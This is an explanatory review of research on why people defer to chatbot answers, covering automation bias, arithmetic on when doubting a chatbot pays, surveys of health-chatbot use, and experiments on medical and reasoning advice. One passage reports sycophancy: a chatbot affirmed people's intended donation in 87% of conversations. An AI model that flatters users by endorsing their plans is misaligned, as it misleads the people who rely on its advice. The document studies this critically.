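# Why people defer to chatbot answers on contested factual questions, and what happens when the answers are wrong

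## What it means to defer to a chatbot

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce replies. People use chatbots to write letters and computer code, and also to answer factual questions. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that one in four queries to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, seeks information. Some of these questions are contested, meaning that the public, the experts or both disagree about the answer. People defer to a chatbot when they adopt its answer as their own instead of working the question out or looking further. Psychologists have studied deference to machines since the 1990s and have found that people both accept wrong output and disregard correct output.

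In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 55-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether a glass of red wine with dinner is good for her heart. It says yes, in moderation, and mentions antioxidants, so she keeps drinking the wine. Specialists have argued over this question for decades. Many studies have found fewer heart attacks among light drinkers than among non-drinkers, but critics respond that the non-drinkers include people who gave up alcohol because they were already ill, which would make light drinking look healthier than it is. The woman learns nothing of this dispute from the chatbot. She may have accepted a wrong answer or a defensible one stated too firmly, and she can't tell which.

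Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude that a source is likely to be right, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and they measure it by whether her final answer follows it. The woman could say in a survey that she doesn't much trust chatbots and still pour the wine, which would be low trust and high reliance.

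Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting or failing to use correct advice. Both can occur in the same group. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, showed a chatbot's answer beside each (three right, three wrong), and let them check other sources. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers, and others never did. The researchers count constant checking as a form of underreliance. This is a slightly broad use of the term, because a person who checks a correct answer and then accepts it has lost some time but has still used the advice.

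Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how often the source is right. Someone who is 90% confident in each answer from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell a source's right answers from its wrong ones. A user can be well calibrated without this ability, because knowing that about one answer in ten is wrong doesn't mean knowing which one.

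### Measuring trust and reliance separately

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from the judge-adviser experiment, which psychologists first developed to study advice between people. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

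If someone estimates a town's population at 100,000, is advised that it is 200,000, and settles on 140,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. When the question has fixed options, researchers count how many people who first chose something else switch to the adviser's option. They need the first answer to distinguish people who were persuaded by the advice from those who already agreed with it. But giving a first answer also gives people something to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot before committing to an answer doesn't have this reason to resist, so these experiments may well understate how far people follow chatbots at home.

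Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, used the design in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in November 2026. Antipov (2026) described the experiments in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") for the Russian news site SecurityLab. Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied some investments, made a provisional decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change how much they invested. Real money depended on the outcome. In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people's decisions about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that focused on trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were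 no more resistant to the AI's recommendation once they received it. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems useful.

Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the movement they found was overreliance. Researchers at the University of Bayreuth (2026) controlled the quality of the advice. Participants chose among investment providers, one of which was always the cheapest for the contribution they had picked. A chatbot or a human adviser recommended either that provider or a worse one. The AI's advice helped people a good deal when it was correct and strongly steered them wrong when it was biased.

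People do not always give human and machine advice equal weight. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts ran a judge-adviser experiment on investments with 384 people. They gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when it was to invest less than they had planned. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports that people stated a stronger preference for human experts in health care than in finance, though they were equally likely to follow an AI's recommendation in both.

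A second experiment from November 2026 found the opposite pattern of trust, but also no clear effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. One group first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a control group decided alone. The 572 participants included those who gave the advice. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human adviser's at 4.35, and they found the chatbot much more convincing. Donations averaged £25.8 after the chatbot's advice, £28.3 after the human's and £30.4 with no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

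Trust may still affect donations, because the chatbot and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot's averaged £36.7 and the humans' £35.9, so people could have followed one more closely and still donated much the same amount. Maier and colleagues also found that the chatbot affirmed the person's intended action in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. People who trust advice that endorses their plan have little reason to change it, so their trust is hard to detect from what they donate. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the same model outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. A decision about how much to donate has no correct answer, so the experiment bears only indirectly on factual questions. Like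 the London experiments, though, it suggests that surveys of how much people trust chatbots are a poor substitute for observing what they do.

### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Researchers found the same gap between attitude and behavior in aviation, decades before chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study what happens when a computer monitors an aircraft's systems and prompts the crew. They used the term automation bias for people's tendency to let a machine's output replace their own effort to find and weigh information. *Automation Bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, describes the computer's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and divides the resulting errors into two kinds. Omission errors occur when a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors occur when a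 person follows a wrong prompt, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Professional pilots made such errors in a simulator study by the group, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alert system displayed a false engine-fire warning during the flight, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down on the warning alone. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

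The best-known numbers come from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The 80 volunteers kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had the aid, which displayed prompts. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but fallible and that the gauges were always right. People with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. People with the aid also followed its false prompts 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

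Those percentages are widely cited, usually without the results for the task as a whole. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment (the error figures match), gives both. Of the 88 events on which the aid's prompt was correct, people with the aid handled about 83 properly and people without it about 72. Over all 100 events, the aided group scored 89% and the unaided group 84%. The aid introduced a new type of mistake but still improved performance overall. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who made more errors were also more inclined to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

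Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling people to verify every prompt, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to either type of error. Teaching people beforehand about the two errors and how they arise did help them follow fewer false prompts, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer events.

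In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argued that trust in a machine should match what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to use a system where it fails, and distrust leads them to leave a capable one unused. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, varying with the function and the occasion. A person could sensibly believe a chatbot about the boiling point of ethanol, for example, and doubt it about yesterday's court ruling.

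Two later papers seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people bet on forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it afterwards, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) used the judge-adviser design and found that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

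What participants had seen explains much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the correct answers, so they could see how often the model had been right. Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had seen no errors. The woman with the wine is closer to the second group, since no one will ever tell her whether that answer was right. Researchers have run separate experiments on how people respond when they do find out.

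### Four kinds of question

Whether deference is sensible also depends on the question. The simplest questions have settled answers that are easy to check, such as how much alcohol a standard American drink contains (about 14 grams). For these, it is reasonable to accept the chatbot's answer when a mistake would matter little and to look it up when a mistake would matter more. Even these answers can go out of date. One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person, and the correct answer changed from Suriname to Guyana soon after the experiment ended.

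Other questions are settled among experts but disputed in public, such as whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies in several countries have found that it does not. A parent cannot rerun those studies, and an online search will turn up a lot of argument, but the amount of argument is hardly evidence about vaccines. If the chatbot's answer reports the expert finding, the parent is right to accept it, and can check whether medical bodies in several countries actually hold the view the chatbot attributes to them. Rejecting the answer because "people disagree" would be underreliance.

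Experts still disagree about the wine question, so it makes sense to defer to a chatbot on the state of the debate, including each side's arguments and the studies behind them, but not to accept any verdict it presents as settled. On this account, the plain yes the woman received was a poor answer, and would still be one even if later trials favoured wine.

Finally, some questions can't be answered from the available evidence. Suppose she asks whether the wine has kept her, personally, from having a heart attack so far. She would be right to accept "no one knows" as the answer and to doubt anything more specific, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she hadn't drunk it.

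A person new to a subject often cannot tell a public dispute from a scientific one, and a chatbot can answer all four kinds of question with the same fluency. Which kind she is asking is itself a factual question, and she may end up asking the chatbot that too.

### When doubting the machine pays

Advice to "be sceptical" of chatbots sounds free of charge, but some arithmetic shows otherwise. Let e be the chatbot's error rate. A user who accepts everything is right 1 − e of the time. Now let her doubt some of the answers. She rejects a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, and after rejecting an answer she has a chance r of being right by her own efforts. She gains when she rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one, which happens with frequency e·d·r. She loses when she rejects a right answer and ends up wrong, with frequency (1 − e)·f·(1 − r). Doubt raises her accuracy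 only if

e·d·r > (1 − e)·f·(1 − r)

If a chatbot errs one time in ten and a user is right half the time on her own, then e = 0.1 and r = 0.5. The left side is 0.05d and the right side is 0.45f, so d must exceed 9f. If she rejects 5% of the correct answers, she must catch more than 45% of the wrong ones to be right more often than someone who accepts every answer.

Calibration alone will not make her more accurate than the chatbot. Suppose she knows it is wrong a tenth of the time and rejects a tenth of its answers at random, so that d and f are both 0.1. Her accuracy drops from 90% to 86%. To benefit from rejecting answers, she has to be able to tell wrong ones from right ones, and how well she must do this depends heavily on r. If she is right 90% of the time on her own, as the chatbot is, d only has to exceed f. If she is guessing among four options, so that r is 0.25, d has to be more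 than 27 times f.

This is also why the students' commission errors in the flight simulator were such clear mistakes. Their gauges were never wrong, so a student who looked at them had an r close to 1 and risked almost nothing by doubting a prompt. People with a health question seldom have a source that reliable. If the question is easy to check, a good reference work is nearly as reliable, and a short search can raise r enough to make doubt worthwhile. If the question is publicly disputed, r depends on where they look after rejecting the answer, and a badly chosen website can leave them worse off than the chatbot would have.

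The calculation changes slightly for yes-or-no questions, because r is no longer a single number. Rejecting the chatbot's answer leaves only the opposite one, which is right only if the chatbot was wrong. The condition becomes e·d > (1 − e)·f, so with an error rate of one in ten, d must again exceed nine times f. For questions that are open or unanswerable, the formula works only if "experts disagree" or "nobody knows" counts as the right answer. A chatbot that gives firm verdicts on such questions may have a much higher e there than on plain facts, and doubt then helps at a lower ratio of d to f. At e = 0.4 and r = 0.5, d has to exceed only one and a half times f.

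The inequality weights all mistakes equally, but in medicine some are often more harmful than others. If accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side is multiplied by c. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together may end up in hospital if she accepts a wrong "yes", while doubting a right one leads only to a needless call to the pharmacist. With c = 9 and an error rate of one in ten, she does better than if she accepted every answer, provided she rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

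## Two experiments on medical advice for the public

About a third of American adults put health questions to chatbots. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had sought advice on their physical or mental health from an AI tool in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported 34% from a Pew Research Center survey in June. The survey listed eight reasons for consulting a chatbot about health, and the 34% were those who chose at least one. A quarter of all adults said they did it to work out what was causing their symptoms. When Pew asked in October 2025 how often people got health information from chatbots, 22% answered "sometimes" or more often (Pew Research Center, *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information*,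 2026). Some of the difference between 22% and 34% probably comes from the wording, because a list of specific uses reminds people of things they have done.

KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least once a month in May 2026, up from 17% when it asked the same question in June 2024. An earlier survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about a quarter of adults had ever used AI for this purpose. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Doctors remain a much more common source. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year, and 68% had used a search engine.

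### What users think of the answers

How favourably people rate chatbots' health answers also depends on the survey question. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked users "how helpful is the health and medical information you get". A quick, clear answer can seem helpful even if it is wrong. Pew had asked about accuracy the previous October, and the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported much less favourable results.

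| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, March 2026 | People who had used AI for physical health | Trust in AI to provide reliable health information | 69% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| KFF, March 2026 | People who had not | The same | 18% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | People who use chatbots for health | How helpful the information is | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat |
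| Pew, October 2025, in Healthcare Dive | People who get health information from chatbots | How accurate the information is | 18% extremely or very, 23% not too or not at all |
| KFF, May 2026 | People who use AI for health monthly | Confidence in telling true from false AI health information | 69% very or somewhat confident |

A person could easily give all the favourable answers except the one about accuracy if she thought a chatbot was right fairly often, liked its convenience, and expected to notice its mistakes. Among people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate. Use may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may stop using them, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

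The last row of the table matters most here because it shows how people rate their own ability to tell true information from false. Among adults who use AI for health less than monthly or never, 51% were confident they could do so.

In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health followed up with a professional. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, which is more than half of the young users. Many of their questions may not have needed a doctor, but a late-2025 survey of 5,660 adults by West Health and Gallup provides more direct evidence of reliance. According to DHInsights (2026), it found that one in seven patients avoided a clinical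 visit after using AI. An Associated Press story on the survey, which PBS (2026) carried, begins with Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

None of these surveys recorded whether the advice was right. Two experiments did, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

### Lay people rate doctors and GPT-3

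In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people without medical training can tell a good medical answer from a poor one. They took 150 anonymous questions and the physicians' replies from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer patients. They put the same questions to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released before ChatGPT.

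One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that doctors treat it by putting a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. That answer sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know what causes the condition.

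Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate: "yes" (three points), "maybe" (two) or "no" (one). The researchers classed answers with at least 10 of the possible 12 points as high accuracy (56%) and the rest as low accuracy (44%). They then drew 30 answers from each group and added 30 of the doctors' answers.

Each person in three groups of about 100 then read ten of the 90 answers, chosen at random. One group guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and rated their confidence at close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

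Another group didn't know where the answers came from. They judged whether each answer was valid, then imagined themselves as the patient and rated it on five-point scales.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
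| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy answers scored reliably higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on average, but those differences could be due to chance. People's willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the three kinds of answer, so there was no sign that they were more reluctant to follow the low-accuracy ones.

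Each person in the last group read a randomly assigned label at the start saying that all their answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Overall, the labels made little difference. People trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more under the "doctor" label than under either of the others, but that label did not increase trust in the low-accuracy answers. Perhaps people noticed a weakness in those answers that the label could not make up for, which would mean they could tell good answers from bad to some extent after all. The evidence for this is thin, since the group had only about 100 people spread over three labels.

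### What the ratings can and can't show

The "low accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called wrong, because three maybes and a yes add up to nine points. The physicians also knew that they were judging a machine, which may be part of the reason some answers were placed in that group. When six other physicians judged answers from doctors and GPT-3 without knowing the source, they found no reliable difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know, rated GPT-3 well below the doctors. The blind comparison covered all 150 questions, not just the 30 low-accuracy answers that lay people read, so it doesn't show that those 30 were accurate. It does suggest that HealthTap replies were a low standard, and that lay people who rated GPT-3 as highly as these doctors were less foolish than the headline result implies.

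*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* also relies on participants' ratings rather than their behaviour. The published abstract, on the paper's MIT Media Lab page, describes a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice", based on a rating of 3.85 out of 5 from people who had no symptoms and nothing at stake. In Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, what people said about AI poorly predicted how much its advice influenced them, and there is no reason to expect people imagining themselves as patients to predict their own behaviour better. The abstract also counts seeking unnecessary medical attention as a harm, but seeing a doctor is one of the better ways to find out that the AI's answer was wrong.

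The doctors' answers were about as long as GPT-3's, averaging 47 words against 44 for its high-accuracy answers and 40 for its low-accuracy ones, so brevity doesn't explain the doctors' poor showing. Nor did the answers differ reliably on a standard readability formula. But people said they understood the doctors' answers less well, rating them 3.97 out of 5 against about 4.5 for both kinds of GPT-3 answer. Untidy writing may be the reason, judging by the examples in the paper. One doctor, replying to a patient with headaches after a brain injury, pasted the patient's question into the answer and then used half-sentences to advise seeing a neurologist. GPT-3 wrote complete sentences with no typing errors. If people take clean prose as a sign of care, they will rate a well-written answer above a messy one even when only the messy one is right.

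The objection that GPT-3 is obsolete has more force. People now consult far better models, and an experiment from the GPT-3 era can't show how often today's chatbots mislead patients. The finding about people may last longer, but doubt that helps them with a poor chatbot can make them less accurate with a better one. If calling an answer invalid counts as rejecting it, the lay raters rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, a ratio of 2.6. By the arithmetic in the previous section, someone who is right half the time on her own gains from doubting a chatbot with GPT-3's 44% rate of poor answers as long as the ratio is above about 1.3. With a chatbot that errs one time in ten, she needs a ratio above nine, so a ratio of 2.6 would leave her less accurate than if she accepted everything. People's ability to spot errors might also change as models improve, since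 the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

Shekar and colleagues tested only single answers to single questions. They note that a doctor would normally ask for more information before answering. Many chatbot users would also ask for more information, and this back-and-forth matters a great deal.

### Ten scenarios, three models and the usual sources

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues let people hold whole conversations with large language models (LLMs). They collected the data from August to October 2024, and Nature Medicine published the experiment in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems someone might face at home, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets an extremely severe headache. Each scenario included irrelevant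 details of the person's life and medical history, so that participants had to work out what mattered.

The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, took up to two scenarios each. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care for the person described: self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. They also named every medical condition they thought relevant to that choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

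The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One group talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to Meta's Llama 3, and one to Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

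When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario and asked the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, then roughly 47% of the control group did. Control group members were also more likely to name conditions from the doctors' list of serious "red flags". No chatbot group differed reliably from the control group on where to seek care, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

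The study's best-known result is the fall from 94.9% to about a third, but part of it may come from the scoring. A response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had more chances. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that offered four or five would have had an advantage. The question of where to seek care avoids this problem because the answer is one of five options, and the gap there is much smaller. Llama 3 on its own, at 48.8%, was not reliably better than the people using it. This question also has the most direct consequences for a patient. Even people who described the case perfectly and followed the model's advice completely would have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better, however, because it applied to human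 answers in all four groups.

### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The models identified relevant conditions much more often when they were given the whole scenario.

Much of this loss began with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Patients also leave out symptoms when they talk to doctors, because they don't know which ones matter, and doctors ask questions to fill the gaps.

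In the most alarming example, two people described to GPT-4o the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models were inconsistent, which is fair, although the detail the other person left out was also the most informative one. Even without it, the advice to lie down was bad, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

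The models also made mistakes. Twice they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In one conversation, the model focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had nothing to do with the illness. In another, the model recommended part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line to someone playing a patient in Britain.

Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. It read a scenario, chatted with one of the models in plain language and then answered the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did but still far below the 94.9% the models scored when given the scenarios directly. Much of the loss seems to come from passing a scenario on in a short chat, even when a language model does it. However, the simulated patients'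 scores did not predict how well people would do on a particular scenario, and for relevant conditions they had no relationship to the human scores. Exam results were also a poor predictor. In several cases, models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, but their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The second loss occurred when users left the chatbot's relevant suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in at least about two-thirds of conversations but in at most about a third of final answers, so users carried it over no more than about half the time. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from picking among the chatbot's suggestions at random.

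### Too little deference, for the most part

On this measure, participants often relied on the chatbot too little rather than too much. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been right 66% to 73% of the time, about twice as often as the actual users.

Some participants also deferred to the chatbot. Two who explained their choices treated it rather like a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some people must also have adopted wrong suggestions, since about two-thirds of the conditions the models mentioned weren't on the doctors' lists. That would help explain why the chatbot groups did worse than the control group rather than equally well. A participant who might have thought of gallstones, or found them on the NHS website, may have dropped the idea after the chatbot suggested something else. The experiment can't measure how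 often this happened because participants, unlike those in a judge-adviser experiment, did not record an answer before chatting.

Other participants handled the chatbot well. In the kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Another participant deliberately held back some symptoms and used them to check the conditions the chatbot suggested, a clever way to test a source when you can't check its answer directly. But many participants unintentionally narrowed what the chatbot was likely to consider by asking closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

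People had some sense of how they were doing, since they were more confident in their choice of care when it was right. But the GPT-4o group was about as confident overall as the control group, and its members were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had just done worse at naming conditions than people with a search engine. Nobody had told them how they did, and most medical chats at home also end without that feedback.

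The control group had advantages that patients elsewhere might lack. The NHS website is free and carefully written, and it covers the common conditions used in the scenarios, so British participants had a fairly high chance of being right without the chatbot. The researchers caution that results might differ for rare conditions. Participants were also acting out a written case. Someone with real pain would know exactly where it hurt and would have more reason to keep asking, but fear might make her a worse judge of the answers.

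Doctors can also fail to get the full benefit of AI help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### One weakness, two outcomes

Shekar and colleagues found that people gave poor answers about as much credit as doctors' answers, while Bean and colleagues found that people failed to pick out good ones. The two results are compatible if the people in both experiments were poor at telling good answers from bad. People who can't judge a single plausible answer will probably accept it, right or wrong, and if they have to choose among four plausible conditions from a conversation, they will often leave out the right one. Lay people called 95%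 of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and people who chose among the chatbots' suggestions raised the share of relevant conditions only from 34.0% to 38.7%. Yet 69% of the monthly users in KFF's poll were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false.

General advice to trust chatbots more would therefore have helped the participants who ignored a correct suggestion, but it would have harmed anyone who read a bad GPT-3 answer about surgery. Advice to trust them less would have had the opposite effects.

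### What better models could change

Bean and colleagues tested models that are now two years old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether patients would benefit. Their data show which improvements would matter most, but can't establish how people fare with the chatbots of late 2026.

Let m be the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, and s the share of those in which the user includes it in the final answer. Ignoring people who think of the condition by themselves,

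share of correct final answers = m × s

In the experiment, a relevant condition came up roughly 69% of the time (m), and users then picked it out at most about half the time (s), which is consistent with the roughly one third who named one. If a new model raised m to 100% and users chose as before, about half would name a relevant condition, only just beating the control group's estimated 47%. If m stayed the same and users picked out the relevant condition every time it came up, 69% would succeed. A model that knows more medicine mainly improves m, which was already the higher of the two numbers.

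Raising m depends largely on getting the facts from the patient. A chatbot could ask, as a doctor does, where the pain is, when it started and whether it came on suddenly before it suggests anything. Medical records could also help, because they can supply history that a patient forgets to mention, though they won't include a headache that started ten minutes ago. By early 2026 several large technology companies had launched health products that let users connect or upload their records, and in KFF's March poll 41% of people who had used AI for health said they had given it personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

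A chatbot could raise s by giving only the most likely explanation, the one dangerous possibility that the patient should rule out, and a plain statement of where to go and how soon. Users would then have fewer options and be less likely to choose badly. But they would be in nearly the same position as Shekar's participants, who read one fluent answer and could hardly tell whether it was good. The student at the cinema may settle on migraine and go home if he gets a list of conditions. He will probably follow a single instruction, but that instruction may be right or wrong depending on whether he typed the word "suddenly".

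## Reasoning tests with a chatbot set to give wrong answers

Bean and colleagues couldn't control how good each participant's advice was, because it depended partly on what the participant typed. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, did control it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people short puzzles and the option of asking a chatbot, which they had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They chose which at random, so any reliable difference in people's accuracy between the two must come from the chatbot's answers. The three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each of them one person's attempt at one puzzle. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

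### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, but many people immediately think of 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Psychologists use such questions to test whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily.

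*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) discusses two common objections to the test: many people have already seen the questions, and brainteasers may reveal little about how people handle messier decisions. Shaw and Nave dealt with the first objection by using seven reworded questions, but the second still applies.

A chatbot, a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, appeared next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification and in the same confident tone. Asked about the bat and ball, a chatbot set to be wrong might reply that the ball costs 10 cents, because $1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents. The subtraction is correct, and many people have just done it in their heads. The reply would confirm the answer for someone who already had 10 cents in mind, and give someone who had begun to doubt it a reason to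 stop doubting. Either of them could catch the mistake in a few seconds by adding up the two prices.

### What people did with the answers

In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no chatbot. The other 238 could open one on any question, ask it whatever they liked and then type in any answer.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People who had it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions on which people never opened the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of the questions where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

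The last figure, about four out of five, covers only the questions on which people opened the chat. They opened it on about half of the questions, so they saw and followed a wrong answer on roughly 42% of the questions for which the chatbot was set to give one. The wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so a person who would have written "10 cents" anyway still counts as having followed the chatbot.

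The unaided group makes it possible to estimate how many people the chatbot actually misled. Suppose it made no difference on questions where people left it closed. Then the whole drop of 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, came from the 52.8% of questions on which they opened it:

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they ended with that answer about 80 times in 100. They would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those 80 cases. When the chatbot was right, the same calculation gives a gain of about 46 in 100.

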